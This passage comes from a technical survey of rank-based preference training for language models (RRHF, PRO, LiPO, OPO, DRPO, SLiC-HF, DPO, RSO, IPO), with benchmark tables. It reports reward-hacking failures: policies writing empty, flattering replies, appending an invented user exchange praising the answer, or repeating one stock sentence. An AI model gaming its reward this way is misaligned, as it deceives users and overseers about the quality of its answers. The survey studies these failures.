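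The group also tested whether the trained policy could serve as a reward model by counting how often p was higher for the reply that people had preferred in held-out pairs. The trained policy ranked 61.75 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 68.49 percent for the reward model used to train it. Alpaca scored 45.13 percent before training and 46.03 percent after PPO, both below chance. PPO therefore raised Alpaca's reward without making it able to rank these replies, while RRHF transferred much of the reward model's ranking to the policy, including any errors.

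RRHF did not match PPO in a later comparison. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B on HH-RLHF and tuned PPO carefully, with much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. PPO scored 0.718 with the tuning and 0.706 without it, while RRHF scored 0.523 and the supervised model 0.532. GPT-4 preferred RRHF's answers to the supervised model's in 29% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 34%, with 37% tied.

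Xu and colleagues concentrated on DPO and PPO, so they may not have gotten the best results RRHF can produce. Other tests rank it in the middle. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark that can correct for answer length, *SimPO* (2024) reports a length-corrected win rate of 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with RRHF. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, followed the same setup and measured 24.0 percent for the model before training, 40.2 percent for DPO and 43.8 percent for SimPO.

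### The best responses in the pool

The most informative result in *RRHF* is that the trained model's average test reward was consistently close to the average reward of the best training response to each prompt. The researchers concluded that RRHF learns to reproduce best-of-n selection. In the table, the response pools in the first three and last three rows also contain the two dataset replies.

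| Starting model and source of responses | All responses | Best per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, beam search | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca, beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft, beam search | −1.50 | −1.15 | −1.14 |
| Any of the three, dataset replies only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round, fresh samples | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
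| Third round, fresh samples | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the fourth row, the three models trained only on the two replies from the dataset. They started between −1.89 and −1.18 and all ended at −1.31, which was worse than where Alpaca had started. The pool of responses determined the result, and the starting model mattered mainly because it had generated most of the pool.

A developer can therefore raise the limit by adding better responses from elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues did this with Wombat, an Alpaca model trained on five responses per prompt: two from ChatGPT and one each from an InstructGPT model, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT ranked the responses by rating each on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 points against 574 for an Alpaca model that had simply been trained on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT beat Wombat by 669 to 548.

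A fixed pool also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model, because training uses only the scores given to the responses in the pool at the start. If the policy drifts toward a new kind of text that would score very highly, that text is never scored, so the loss doesn't push the policy further in that direction. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 triggers a fault and gets an enormous score. With four samples per prompt, such a response enters the pool for about 4 prompts in 1,000. It ranks first for those prompts, but any similar responses the policy produces later are not rewarded. The ranking loss also falls to zero once the policy ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order as the reward model.

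The limit does not cover faults that are already common in the pool, nor does a fixed pool rule out overoptimization altogether. Wu and colleagues trained on fixed pairs with a loss that is RRHF's ranking loss plus a margin, without the SFT loss:

max(0, γ − (p_w − p_l)),

where p_w and p_l are the policy's scores for the preferred and rejected response. With γ = 0 this is RRHF's loss for a single pair. They tried six values of γ from 0 to 1. Larger margins pushed the two responses further apart throughout, but win rates judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. By this evidence, RRHF's lack of a margin is itself a safeguard, since it stops at the point where the order is right, though it may also give up some improvement.

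The regularity weakens in the last two rows of the table, as fresh samples come in. The reward gap between the best training responses and the trained model grew from 0.07 in the first round to 0.19 and then 0.29. The models had learned to continue past the end of their answer and write an imaginary exchange in which the user confirms that the answer was harmless and helpful, which the reward model scored highly. The researchers cut this text from the test responses but not from the training responses. When they left it in the test responses, the test reward again came close to the best training reward, so much of the widening gap probably comes from the reward for this added text.

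Human evaluation, however, showed some benefit from one round of fresh samples. In 100 comparisons, the second-round model beat the first-round model 10 times, tied 90 times and never lost. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues, who found an advantage for fresh samples on two of their three tasks.

### Sampling from the changing policy

Yuan and colleagues then ran RRHF online, sampling the four responses from a copy of the policy being trained and refreshing that copy every 32 steps. A full run of three passes over the data takes about 3,600 steps, so the copy is refreshed about 112 times, compared with twice in the three-round version. The table shows the results for Alpaca. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the responses, so unnatural text tends to score high.

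| Source of the four responses | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fixed | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Current policy | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Current policy, KL penalty in the score | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The reward of 0.34 was far above anything in the fixed pools, where even the best responses of the third round averaged −0.65. It came from friendly but empty answers. Whatever the user had asked, the model said how great that sounded, thanked the user and itself, and offered more help. The reward model made an ordering error by ranking these responses above real answers.

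Resampling from the changing policy turned the reward model's mild preference for friendly answers into a collapse. The first two runs used the same loss, reward model, starting model and dataset replies, but differed in where the other four responses came from. With the fixed pool, a slightly too friendly answer could win once. In the online run, the policy wrote more answers like it, the friendliest of those won the next comparison, and the process repeated with every refresh. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference of 1.36 points is far larger than the 0.04 that separated repeated runs, and the change in the text is obvious.

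The KL penalty prevented the collapse by changing the ranking. As in the penalized version of RAFT, the group subtracted the penalty from each score before ranking, here with a coefficient of 0.01. Suppose an empty answer scores 0.3 and a useful one −0.9, and that the log ratios of policy to starting model are 150 and 10. The penalized scores are −1.2 and −1.0, so the useful answer now ranks first. But if every reward score were twice as large, the penalized scores would be −0.9 and −1.9, and the empty answer would rank first again. This version of RRHF therefore depends on the size of the reward scores as well as their order. The penalty also requires keeping a reference model in memory and tuning another setting, which RRHF was meant to avoid.

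A smaller experiment shows that such a collapse can go unnoticed. The group trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews from the IMDB dataset and used a classifier for positive sentiment as the reward model.

| Method | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.539 | 35.47 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.796 | 42.92 |
| RRHF, fixed pool | 0.861 | 32.08 |
| RRHF online, no KL penalty | 0.990 | 32.08 |
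| RRHF online, KL penalty | 0.635 | 32.09 |

The model trained with online RRHF and no penalty learned to answer different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone," yet it scores best on these two numbers by a wide margin. Its perplexity did not rise, because a stock phrase is easy to predict. High perplexity can mislead too. In the dialogue experiment, LLaMA trained on a fixed pool had a perplexity of 67.12, higher than that of the collapsed Alpaca.

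Çağatan and Akgün found a similar contrast with a method that does use the size of the scores. SimPO works well on fixed pairs without a reference model. They built its online counterpart, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward bonus for varied output, and used it to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. It overoptimized at every size at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty stayed stable. Lower learning rates helped the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its supervised starting point, whatever the size of the bonus.

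They attribute this to the missing reference model. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back. A bonus for variety instead increases when the policy makes its own responses less probable, so nothing counters the drift. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimized even under extremely tight limits on the size of each update. They ran each configuration only once and describe the explanation as correlational. However, the same pattern appeared with both score-based updates and RRHF's ranking loss, so the ranking loss is unlikely to have caused the collapse in the dialogue experiment.

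## Preference ranking optimization and other listwise losses

RRHF breaks a ranking into pairs and handles each pair separately, whereas a listwise loss treats the whole ranking as a single outcome and trains the policy to make it more probable. Two months after RRHF appeared, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a listwise loss they called PRO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*.

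### Ranking as repeated choice

PRO's loss has the same form as the Plackett-Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices. Somebody picks the best of n responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its score. If the responses in ranked order have scores s_1 to s_n, then

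P(ranking) = Π e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_(k+1)) + … + e^(s_n)), for k = 1 to n − 1.

With two responses there is only one choice to make, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

PRO takes each response's score from the policy. Like RRHF, it uses p, the average log probability per token. The ranking loss is minus the log of the Plackett-Luce probability:

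L_rank = − Σ log [ e^(p_k) / (e^(p_k) + … + e^(p_n)) ], for k = 1 to n − 1.

The full loss adds β times the SFT loss on the top response. Song and colleagues set β to 0.05 × (n − 1)², which gives 0.05 for a pair and 0.8 for a list of five. In this basic form PRO is rank-only, because it uses the reward model only to order the responses.

This example reuses the three correct answers about leap years, ranked A, B, C, and their invented values of p. At the start, the policy gives A a 28.0 percent chance of coming first and B a 52.5 percent chance of beating C. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 14.7 percent, slightly below the one-in-six chance for a random order, and the loss is 1.92. The table compares this loss with RRHF's hinge loss. The "push" is the negative gradient with respect to p, so a positive push raises a response's probability.

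| p for A, B, C | RRHF ranking loss | RRHF push | PRO ranking loss | PRO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2, −0.9, −1.0 | 0.5 | +2, −1, −1 | 1.92 | +0.72, +0.10, −0.82 |
| −0.8, −0.9, −1.0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.65 | +0.63, +0.14, −0.78 |
| −0.8, −1.8, −2.8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.72 | +0.33, +0.02, −0.36 |

RRHF's ranking loss falls to zero as soon as the order is right. PRO's gradient barely changes at that point, and it keeps widening the gaps while shrinking only slowly. The top response has little room to rise because its average log probability cannot exceed zero, so the gaps widen mainly as the log probabilities of lower-ranked responses fall, which they can do without limit.

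The difference matters when the ranking is wrong. If a length bias puts the long, incorrect answer D first, RRHF trains on D only through its SFT term, while PRO's ranking loss also pushes D up by 0.71 and would keep doing so.

### The temperatures in PRO

Song and colleagues also thought it unreasonable to penalize a response that is almost as good as the winner as heavily as one that is much worse. Their remedy, "differentiated contrast", divides each p by a temperature. When the loss compares response k with a lower-ranked response i, the temperature is

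T = 1 / (r_k − r_i),

where r is the reward model's score. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying by the score gap. The winner's own p gets the smallest temperature in that step, meaning the largest gap. With reward scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.8 for A, B and C, the two choices become

e^(1.2 p_A) / [e^(1.2 p_A) + e^(1.0 p_B) + e^(1.2 p_C)] and e^(0.2 p_B) / [e^(0.2 p_B) + e^(0.2 p_C)].

The second choice now pushes B and C apart with a force of 0.10 instead of 0.48, which makes sense for two answers that people can hardly tell apart. But the force depends on the size of the reward gap, so the full version of PRO is not a rank-only method. Doubling every score roughly doubles the force, though adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change it.

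In experiments with the SFT term, the rank-only version, which removes the temperatures and with them the score gaps, did about as well as the full one. Removing the temperatures changed the evaluation reward from 55.35 to 55.04 on pairs, from 58.72 to 58.40 on lists with a response from Alpaca, and from 67.97 to 68.40 on lists with one from ChatGPT.

The temperatures mattered a great deal when the SFT term was removed. Training with the Plackett-Luce loss alone, without the SFT term or the temperatures, lowered the reward on the Alpaca lists to 32.33, below LLaMA's 38.94 before fine-tuning. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 22.11 to 2.05. As with RRHF, the ranking loss alone does not stop good responses from becoming less likely along with the bad ones.

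Song and colleagues suggest that the temperatures help by reducing the penalty on near-ties. The temperatures may also help by pushing p up, which is normally the role of the SFT term. In the tempered choice of A above, if all three values of p rise by the same amount, A's term grows faster than B's and the loss falls. In a list of two, both responses have the same multiplier, so this effect disappears. The results are consistent with this explanation, since with temperatures but no SFT term, BLEU was 9.85 for pairs, and 18.29 and 21.84 for the two kinds of three-response list.

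### Who wrote the candidates

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF. The dataset has two replies per prompt, and they added a third from either Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the three replies, and a different one scored the trained policies on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Two dataset replies | Plus one from Alpaca | Plus one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
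| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest in two of the three columns and second to DPO in the other. With ChatGPT's responses, it nearly matched ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. But scores varied more with the set of responses than with the loss. Adding one response from ChatGPT raised the score of plain fine-tuning by 15 points, more than any change of loss did on a fixed set of responses. RRHF's results had similarly depended on the best response in the pool.

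Most of PRO's advantage over plain fine-tuning came from contrasting the top response with the others. When the researchers kept only the first factor of the loss, which ignores the order below first place, the reward fell by 0.61 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.22 on the ChatGPT lists. Each list had only two responses below the top one, so this change discarded the order of just one pair.

The group then extended the lists to five responses. Adding more ChatGPT responses kept improving the result, while Alpaca responses after the first added little. Variety also helped, as one response each from Alpaca and Curie (a weaker OpenAI model) worked better in lists of four than two from Alpaca. A mixture of responses from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT worked nearly as well as three from ChatGPT.

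These comparisons don't isolate the effect of list length. Adding a ChatGPT response often gives the model a better top-ranked response to imitate, and the SFT weight β also rises sixteenfold as the list grows from two responses to five.

Human judges favored PRO less than the reward model did. They compared replies from the version trained on pairs against the dataset's preferred replies, and PRO won 22.5 percent of the time, tied 56.25 percent and lost 21.25 percent. GPT-4 gave it 55 percent wins and about 41 percent losses. Song and colleagues read both results as clear support for PRO, although its wins and losses with human judges were nearly equal.

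### LiPO and the weighting of pairs

Search engines face a similar problem when they order documents for a query, and a field called learning to rank has produced dozens of losses for it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, treated the prompt as the query and the responses as documents, which let them place existing alignment methods on a map of known losses. The policy's score for a response is

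s = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

with β = 0.05. A logistic loss on pairs gives DPO when there are only two responses. A hinge loss on pairs gives a version of SLiC, a close relative of RRHF. The Plackett-Luce loss, known in that field as ListMLE, covers PRO and a listwise form of DPO. Strictly, PRO only shares the formula, because it scores responses without a reference model.

Liu and colleagues object that nearly all these losses discard the label values. A list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 trains the policy exactly as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 does. Their alternative, LiPO-λ, keeps the logistic loss on every pair but multiplies it by

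|G_i − G_j| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|, with G = 2^ψ − 1 and D = log(1 + rank).

The product is the amount a ranking metric would change if the two responses swapped places. The first factor depends on each response's label, ψ, which is its average predicted chance of beating the responses in its list. This factor gives the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. The second factor depends on each response's current rank in the policy's own ordering, which changes during training. In a list of eight, a pair in the policy's first two places gets about 21 times the weight of a pair in its last two places with the same first factor.

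LiPO-λ therefore uses more than the ranks when a reward model supplies the labels. The effect of miscalibration is bounded, though, because the labels are average probabilities. A label cannot exceed 1 however overconfident the reward model is, and if every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1, the labels contain only the ranks.

To test the losses, the group sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and compared them in pairs using an 11-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows win rates in percent against the target texts, according to the same reward model and PaLM 2, a separate language model.

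| Loss | TL;DR: reward model | TL;DR: PaLM 2 | HH-RLHF: reward model | HH-RLHF: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Logistic on pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than a logistic loss on all the pairs from the same lists, so treating the ranking as a whole brought no gain in itself. LiPO-λ improved on both, clearly on HH-RLHF and by about the margin of error on TL;DR when PaLM 2 was the judge. On TL;DR, people chose its summary as the best of three 40 percent of the time, against 19 percent for the pairwise loss and 16 percent for Plackett-Luce. On HH-RLHF, they chose its response 27 percent of the time, against 20 percent for each of the other two.

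Some of LiPO-λ's advantage seems to come from the label values. It did worse on both datasets when Liu and colleagues replaced every label gap with the same constant, so that only ranks affected the weights. They also tried LiPO-λ on OpenAssistant conversations, where people had ranked three responses without scoring them, so the labels (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17) came from the ranks alone. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons, the pairwise loss 25.5 percent and Plackett-Luce 23.5 percent. The lead over the pairwise loss is only two or three of the 155 test prompts, so it isn't evidence for or against a rank-only version.

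### Losses built on NDCG

LiPO-λ's weights are based on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which divides each response's gain by the log of one plus its place in the policy's order, then sums the results. Dividing DCG by its highest possible value gives the normalized version, NDCG, which equals 1 for a perfect order. Suppose the four leap-year answers have labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Policy's order | NDCG |
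|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.99 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.98 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.91 |
| D, A, B, C | 0.74 |

Swapping B and C barely lowers NDCG because their labels are close. Swapping A and B lowers it over five times as much as swapping C and D, although the label gap is smaller, because A and B are at the top of the ranking. If noise in the reward model exchanges the labels of two nearly equal answers, a loss based on NDCG hardly changes, whereas Plackett-Luce trains the policy toward the wrong order as strongly as it did toward the right one. The emphasis on the top does harm when a systematic error puts a bad answer first, because matching that error then reduces the loss the most.

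NDCG cannot be used directly as a loss because it changes only when two responses swap places, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) introduces OPO, which replaces exact sorting with a table of probabilities that each response occupies each place, and calculates NDCG from that table.

Their dataset had eight responses per prompt, drawn from several models and labeled by a reward model called ArmoRM. They trained Mistral-7B with different losses and measured win rates against the supervised model. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two sets of general chat questions. The average in the last column also includes judgments from ArmoRM and another reward model.

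| Loss | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | 74.75 | 52.19 | 67.38 |
| Best against each of the others | 86.69 | 63.44 | 79.23 |
| All pairs | 82.79 | 61.56 | 78.25 |
| Plackett-Luce | 83.46 | 66.56 | 79.35 |
| LiPO-λ's weights | 86.13 | 69.06 | 80.71 |
| OPO | 87.54 | 67.81 | 80.85 |

Using more than two of the eight responses added 11 to 13 points to the average, and the losses that did so differed from one another by less than 3 points. OPO had the highest average, but it beat LiPO-λ's weights by only 0.14 points and led on just one of the four measures. Its lead was more consistent with Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model, where it came first on three measures.

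Two of the group's other tests help show how much the exact numbers matter. Replacing the gain 2^ψ − 1 with ψ itself lowered OPO's win rate from 64.25 to 63.49 percent. This distortion is monotone but very mild, since the two curves never differ by more than 0.09 between 0 and 1. In the other test, policies got worse as the approximation came closer to true NDCG. The group suspects that the exact metric forces an order on responses of similar quality and provides no learning signal where it is flat.

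*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) smooths NDCG in a different way. Its method, DRPO, sorts the responses by repeatedly comparing neighbors and lets each swap happen partially. It also drops the reference model and adds a margin that depends on the rank. On HH-RLHF, with lists of eight and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, DRPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred replies in 69.1 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The figure was 63.0 percent for LiPO, 56.2 percent for DPO on all pairs, 55.1 percent for DPO with Plackett-Luce and 37.6 percent for PRO, which did no better than the supervised model.

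The NDCG loss accounts for only part of that lead. With the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, DRPO won 42.8 percent of comparisons. It won 38.3 percent without the new scoring rule, and 33.1 percent with the rule but without the NDCG loss. These figures have errors of 3 to 5 points. The advantage shrank on a larger model. After training Mistral-7B on a public set of AI-rated responses, DRPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3 percent for LiPO and 15.1 percent for DPO.

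### Longer lists and listwise losses

The claim that lists beat pairs combines two ideas, that more responses per prompt help and that comparing them as a whole list helps, and the evidence for them is very different. Training on more than two responses per prompt helped in all four sets of experiments. Liu and colleagues found that most losses improved with more than two responses, including losses that compare only two at a time, though only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as lists grew to eight. Zhao and colleagues found that many methods peaked at eight. But longer lists also require more sampled text and more reward-model scoring, and none of these comparisons used the same compute on more prompts instead.

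The evidence that a loss should treat the list as a whole is weaker. Plackett-Luce, the most purely listwise of these losses, roughly tied with all-pairs training in three papers. Zhou and colleagues report that listwise methods beat DPO even with lists of two. A list of two is a pair, so that advantage must come from something else, such as how the methods score responses.

In a later comparison on programming questions, a pairwise loss even outperformed two listwise ones. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, trained Llama 2-7B on answers from Stack Exchange. On PrefHit, their measure of how well a model matches the community's preferences, RRHF scored 0.330, PRO 0.303 and DPO with Plackett-Luce 0.257. They present this as a success for listwise methods because they count RRHF as one, but RRHF's loss is a sum over separate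 pairs.

Much of the benefit of a long ranking may come from having several worse responses to contrast with the best one. This would explain why PRO performed only slightly worse when it ignored the order below first place, and why comparing the best response with each of the others worked about as well as using all pairs. *STAIF* (2026), a method for complex instructions, uses only the Plackett-Luce term that contrasts the best response with the rest, and leaves the others unranked.

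Developers still use full rankings where they can construct them. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the Plackett-Luce form of DPO to ranked chains of video captions. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models, because a set of rankings may reflect more than one objective. With k models and m responses, this would require k × m passes through a network at every step, so MoPLEx runs only a few "anchor" responses in full and estimates the output for the others.

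### Noisy rankings and gold reward

The main experiments with PRO, LiPO, OPO and DRPO all used the reward model's rankings without added noise. The formulas suggest how two of the losses would respond to noise. In the earlier leap-year example, random noise swapped B and C about 39 percent of the time. If a policy is trained on many such pairs, the opposing pushes from the Plackett-Luce loss cancel when the policy's score gap reaches log(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. For A and B, which swap only 8 percent of the time, they cancel at a gap of about 2.4. A loss that uses only ranks can thus recover some of the reward model's confidence from how often the order changes. RRHF's hinge loss settles at a gap of zero in both cases.

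This does not help with systematic errors such as a bias towards length, because Plackett-Luce training treats their consistency as certainty.

Work on listwise training with unreliable rankings is recent. According to *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier methods for robust preference training mainly dealt with pairs and allowed for errors in the choice of prompts or data. The paper's method keeps the list of responses fixed and allows for errors in their ranking.

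These experiments also do not show when listwise training starts to overoptimize. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label responses, select checkpoints and calculate one of the two automatic win rates. On HH-RLHF, LiPO-λ's win rate was 92.6 percent according to that model and 47.9 percent according to PaLM 2. The two models may apply different standards, so the gap does not prove overoptimization, but keeping the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward is a poor safeguard against it. The human ratings are reassuring about how LiPO-λ compares with the other losses, since their checkpoints were all selected the same way.

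Zhou and colleagues tracked their policies throughout training. NDCG and the win rate rose together, which they took as support for NDCG as a target. However, the same DeBERTa reward model rated the lists and determined the win rate, so the curves compare one form of proxy reward with another and would not have shown a fall in gold reward.

When Yang and colleagues removed the ranking part of their own loss in the programming experiments, the score from a public reward model rose from 22.3 to 24.2, but PrefHit fell from 34.8 to 32.6.

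All four methods also trained on fixed pools of responses. Liu and colleagues suggest sampling new responses from the policy as it changes as a next step. RRHF collapsed when it did this without a KL penalty, and a Plackett-Luce loss is less constrained than RRHF's because its gradient never reaches zero, even when the responses are ranked correctly. *Follow the Winners* (2026) uses the Plackett-Luce likelihood in reinforcement learning, and its derivation adds a KL penalty that ordinary listwise ranking losses lack.

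## Preference pairs picked by a reward model: SLiC-HF, DPO and their overoptimization

A simpler way to use a ranking is to keep only two of its responses. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks a winner and a loser, and the policy learns to make the winner more probable relative to the loser. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which samples five responses and pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. MINT, the 2026 method for emotional-support conversations, does the same with eight samples.

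### Two losses for a pair

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on such pairs with a margin loss. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

The first term resembles RRHF's ranking loss, but it uses the log probability of the whole response instead of the average per token, and it has a margin, δ. With δ = 1, the value in the SLiC-HF experiments, the term is zero once the winner is at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the loser. The second term is an SFT loss with weight λ that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Its target, y_ref, is either a human-written response or the top-ranked sample.

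Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in the same month as a way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from PPO's objective, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

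The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score gap:

loss = −log σ(h), with h = β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

When a reward model labels the pairs, its scores don't appear in either the SLiC-HF or the DPO loss. The scores determine only which response is y_w and which is y_l, so the method is rank-only as long as pair selection also depends only on order.

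### What the losing response adds

Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries per post and ranked them with an 11-billion-parameter model that compares two summaries at a time. A knockout tournament among the eight takes seven comparisons and yields seven pairs. The same ranking model also decided the win rates below, which are against human-written reference summaries.

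| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| Margin loss on human-labeled pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| Margin loss on model-ranked samples | 37.5 | 85.5% |

Training on the winners alone, which is one round of RAFT, gained 20 points, and contrasting winners with losers gained another 20. When people compared four summaries of each of 100 posts, they also favored the model trained with the margin loss, choosing its summary 73 percent of the time, the reference 13 percent, and each of the other two models' summaries 5 percent.

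Some of the improvement may come from length. People also preferred these summaries to those of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by 66 to 34 percent, but the PPO summaries were about four words shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the two models did about equally well.

Training on the human-labeled pairs, which contained summaries by other models, did not converge. The policy's summaries kept getting longer, so the 82.9 percent result comes from a checkpoint chosen partly using the ranking model. Training on the policy's own ranked samples converged reliably.

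### Drawing the samples by score

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, tried to bring the samples closer to those of the best policy under PPO's objective. Their method, RSO, draws 64 responses from the supervised model and accepts each with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. It repeats this until it has eight responses, splits them into pairs, and lets the reward model label each pair's winner.

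RSO uses the gaps between reward scores to choose pairs, but its loss uses only the order within each pair. With the accurate leap-year scores and the RSO paper's β of 0.5, RSO always accepts A on the first pass, while B has a 14 percent chance, C 9 percent and D 0.2 percent. Doubling every score would lower B's chance to 2 percent without changing the ranking. Adding the same amount to every score would not change these chances.

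The table shows win rates, in percent, against the target texts for the 770-million-parameter T5 model trained with the DPO loss. The proxy is the reward model that labeled the pairs, and the judge is PaLM 2.

| Source of pairs | TL;DR: proxy | TL;DR: judge | HH-RLHF: proxy | HH-RLHF: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled dataset | 84.4 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| Supervised model, labeled by the reward model | 88.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 39.6 |
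| RSO | 92.4 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 41.0 |

According to the judge, nearly all of the gain on HH-RLHF came from replacing the dataset's pairs with the model's own responses, and drawing those responses by score added little. Human raters saw a larger benefit from drawing by score. They chose RSO's response as the best of the three 31 percent of the time on HH-RLHF and 48 percent on TL;DR, against 22 and 10 percent for the policy trained on plain samples. On TL;DR, they also chose the policy trained on human-labeled pairs more often than the one trained on plain samples, 21 percent of the time against 10, although both automatic measures ranked those two in the opposite order.

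A rank-only method came close to RSO when it had the same number of samples. On TL;DR, Liu and colleagues ran a knockout tournament, which uses only the order of responses, among all 64 plain samples and trained on the resulting pairs. The judge gave that policy a win rate of 71.1 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for RSO. The tournament yields 63 pairs per prompt while RSO yields four, so the comparison does not isolate what the scores contribute. It does suggest that much of RSO's gain comes from searching more responses.

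### No target for the gap

DPO's loss never reaches zero, which causes a particular problem when a reward model supplies the labels. Let the gap g be the difference between the two log-probability ratios, so that h = β × g. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them choose y_w. The average loss is then lowest at

g = log(p/(1 − p)) / β,

which, as with the Plackett-Luce loss, is finite unless everybody agrees. But a reward model with fixed scores gives the same verdict on a pair every time. The share is always 100 percent, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

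In the leap-year example, B scores only 0.2 higher than C. With β = 0.1, the best policy under PPO's objective would widen the log-probability gap between them by 2 nats, making B about 7 times more probable relative to C than it was before. DPO receives only the label "B beats C", so nothing in its loss marks the right place to stop. When h reaches 3, the gap has widened by 30 nats and B's relative probability has grown by a factor of about 10 trillion, yet the loss still pushes the gap wider with a tenth of its initial strength. Real training usually ends before a pair gets that far, and similar pairs with opposite labels also limit the gap.

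IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the gap a target. In the notation of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss is

(g − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ sets the strength of regularization. With τ = 0.05, the target is 10 nats. If the gap grows past 10, the loss pulls it back, whereas a margin loss would simply stop pushing.

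The next table shows the gap that minimizes each loss when a given share of labels favors y_w. The margin loss here is a version of SLiC with a margin of 10 nats that, like DPO, compares each response with the reference policy.

| Share of labels for y_w | DPO, β = 0.1 | Margin loss | IPO, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 29 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 10 | 10.0 |
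| 100% | no limit | 10 or more | 10 |

A single pair labeled by a reward model always falls in the last row, so IPO's target gap is the same 10 nats whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart. IPO removes DPO's unlimited gap, but it still uses only the ranking and so does not recover the strength of the preference.

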